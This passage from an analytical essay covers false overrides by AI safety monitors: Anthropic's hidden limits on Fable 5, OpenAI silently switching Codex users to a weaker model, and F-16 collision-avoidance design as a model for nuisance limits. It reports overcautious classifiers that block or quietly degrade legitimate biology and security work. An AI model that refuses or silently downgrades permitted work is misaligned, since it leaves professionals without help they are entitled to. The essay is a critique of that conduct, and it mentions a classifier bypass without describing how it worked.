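*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that even safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic criticized the hidden weakening of Fable 5's answers about building language models. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that researchers using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

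When Anthropic apologised and made these overrides visible, it warned that users might experience more false positives while it refined the classifiers. There is a security argument for hiding overrides, because visible ones show attackers which requests the monitor catches. But users can't report a false override they don't notice, so when overrides are hidden, the company loses a main source of evidence about its mistakes. Anthropic's estimate of how much traffic the hidden limits would affect did not show how many of the affected requests were harmless.

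On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the bypass Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the bypass but, as Anthropic acknowledged, flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The missed hazard added little danger, since weaker models could do the same, but the company lost almost three weeks of service because of it. This gives the company a reason to block more than the danger to the public would justify.

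Anthropic introduced the correction for biology on 7 August, after consulting experts, rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and retraining the classifier. In its tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 now handled most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because research topics such as virology still triggered fallbacks.

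Anthropic defends the broad launch by arguing that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The threshold rule gives this argument some support. Most people with a biology question still got an answer from a capable model, so C was low, while the possible loss was enormous. The argument is weaker for a researcher who needed the stronger model's abilities. The August update is also hard to judge without miss rates for the old and new classifiers. Anthropic verified that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but it could still miss meaningfully more of them than the old one did.

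### Programmers switched by mistake

OpenAI had a similar problem in February 2026, when its monitor moved some Codex users from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a paying customer reports that the tool suddenly became slower and felt different one afternoon. The customer turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. A bug had apparently caused the monitor to flag some users by mistake. OpenAI offered identity verification as the remedy, but the customer later wrote that the problem had returned even after verification.

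OpenAI had warned when it released the model that developers and security professionals might be affected while it calibrated its classifiers. Vaughan notes dozens of reports on the tool's public bug tracker in which ordinary development work triggered the monitor. We can't calculate an error rate from these reports without knowing how many users were unaffected, but they do show the harm of a silent switch, because a programmer who gets worse code may spend hours looking for a fault in the prompt or the project.

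Penalties on whole accounts especially hurt people who work in a flagged field. Suppose three flags in a week restrict an account, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless security questions. Someone who asks five such questions a week has about one chance in 100,000 of losing access by mistake. A security engineer who asks 500 has an 88% chance, even though the monitor is no more likely to flag each question.

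For GPT-5.6, OpenAI chose to start with strict safeguards and loosen them as it learned from real use. It reports a tenfold increase in blocking of "potentially harmful" activity, but this figure doesn't show how much of the additional blocked work was harmless. OpenAI also found GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and argued for releasing it so that defenders could use this advantage before it shrinks. If the monitor stops a defender from finding a flaw that a criminal later exploits, the false override has contributed to the attack, and C includes the damage from that attack as well as the defender's lost time.

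### How the F-16 system avoids interrupting pilots

Aircraft engineers learned decades ago that false alarms can defeat a safety system. The F-16 received six successive ground-collision warning systems. Air Force Magazine quotes Amy Burns, who managed the later automatic system at the Air Force Research Laboratory, as saying that the accident rate per flight hour did not change. The warnings had to give pilots time to hear them, understand them and pull up, so they came early enough that pilots found them annoying and ignored them or switched them off.

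The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which rescued the unconscious student over Arizona, flies the recovery itself and so can wait much longer. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, give its requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
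2. Do not interfere: it must not prevent the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions: it must keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

A higher requirement overrides a lower one, and preventing collisions, the system's main purpose, ranks last. The system becomes inactive if preventing a collision might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from completing the mission. In *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force account, Shapiro explains that pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation without the system stepping in.

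The fallback determines when the monitor intervenes. An aircraft can change direction enough to make an old forecast useless several times a second or more, so the computer keeps recalculating the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. If any part of that path touches the terrain on a digital map of the highest ground ahead, the computer starts the recovery. This is the Simplex test for a recoverable state, and a stronger fallback would let the monitor wait even longer.

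Engineers also measured how late the system had to act to avoid annoying pilots. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes flights in which pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety so that the engineers could tell whether the pilots had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The nuisance budget is the time between the point where an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance and the last point where it can still clear the ground.

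According to Burns, pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team set Auto GCAS to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. A pilot who was conscious and aware of the ground would already have pulled up by then. Failing to do so suggests that the pilot has passed out or become disoriented, so waiting this long makes a false override unlikely.

The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Pilots can turn the system off if it irritates them. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, cite a pilot who thought a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn it off. This is a further harm to include in the threshold rule, since a false override can remove the protection against a later, real hazard.

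Auto GCAS entered service in 2014, and Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of crashes of the kinds that had happened before, and accepted that some would still occur. Edwards Air Force Base reports that engineers have since adjusted the predictions and altitude margins, partly to reduce nuisance activations. None of these accounts includes a count of nuisance activations in ordinary service, so the evidence that the system rarely intervenes unnecessarily comes mainly from its design, its tests and the pilots' trust in it.

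### What a language model's monitor should promise

The transparency theorem in Black-Box Simplex describes a monitor that never overrides a safe command, but classifiers cannot meet its conditions. A more realistic requirement would limit false overrides, as the nuisance budget does. The limit should apply separately to each group whose work resembles misuse, because the average rate can be low even when the monitor blocks a whole profession. For example, a company might promise that at most one in 1,000 legitimate sessions by toxicologists will end in an override.

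A company could test this promise by running the monitor on toxicologists' ordinary work without letting it intervene, then asking them which flags were wrong. As with miss rates, supporting a limit of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 legitimate sessions without a wrong flag. The toxicologists would decide what counts as a nuisance, as did the pilots who flew towards the ground.

The F-16's order of priorities suits only some uses of a language model. "Do no harm" should still come first, because an override can hurt someone who needs urgent advice or leave an agent's task half finished. For everyday coding or office work, it is sensible to put "do not interfere" second, because users who are constantly interrupted may switch to a model with weaker safeguards. But someone seeking a biological weapon, unlike a pilot trying to avoid the ground, wants the monitor to fail, and other people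 would suffer if it did. Where weapons are involved, preventing harm should therefore rank above avoiding interference, within a stated limit on how much legitimate work the monitor may block.

Auto GCAS's rule of triggering as late as possible applies only partly to language model monitors. A monitor can wait until just before the software releases a chunk of text or runs an irreversible command, to gather as much evidence as possible. But waiting helps Auto GCAS because a pilot in control behaves differently from one who has passed out. A toxicologist and a poisoner can have the same conversation from beginning to end, so a later decision may be no more accurate than an early one.

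The F-16 also shows how to make an override less surprising. Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as the system gets closer to taking control, and test pilots said this helped them anticipate the override. Lyons and colleagues caution that pilots might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground. A language model that warned users as they approached a limit would create a worse version of this problem, because an attacker could use the warnings to find the limit.

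### When professionals are the ones blocked

The public benefits when a filter stops a weapon, but the filter's mistakes mostly harm biologists, chemists and security engineers. The company that sets the threshold bears only part of that harm. If a drug researcher loses a month, the company may lose a subscription, while patients may wait longer for a treatment. Competition can counter this by pushing companies towards filters that annoy fewer customers, but the pressure is weak when the affected profession makes up a small share of sales.

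One person's false flags could also interrupt the work of a whole hospital or software company. If the organisation has not given each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may temporarily suspend everyone's access.

The companies' main remedy is to verify who the user is, and Anthropic now has a programme that gives life-science professionals looser biology safeguards. Hobbs and Li similarly recommend that aircraft operators be able to adjust the system, because what counts as a nuisance can change with the mission.

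Verification works by changing how likely a flag is to be correct. Suppose that among verified users, one session in 100,000 is harmful instead of one in 10,000. If the monitor in the first example flags a verified user's session, the chance that the session is harmful is 0.095%, down from 0.94%. That is just below the 0.1% threshold for switching to a weaker model, so the system should let the user continue.

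Sessions from other users are then more likely, on average, to be harmful. If half of the million sessions come from verified users and contain five of the 100 harmful ones, the remaining 500,000 contain 95. A flagged session in that group now has a 1.8% chance of being harmful, which is enough to justify a refusal if no milder fallback is available. A student or independent researcher who cannot prove an affiliation would therefore be treated more strictly than before, even though their requests had not changed.
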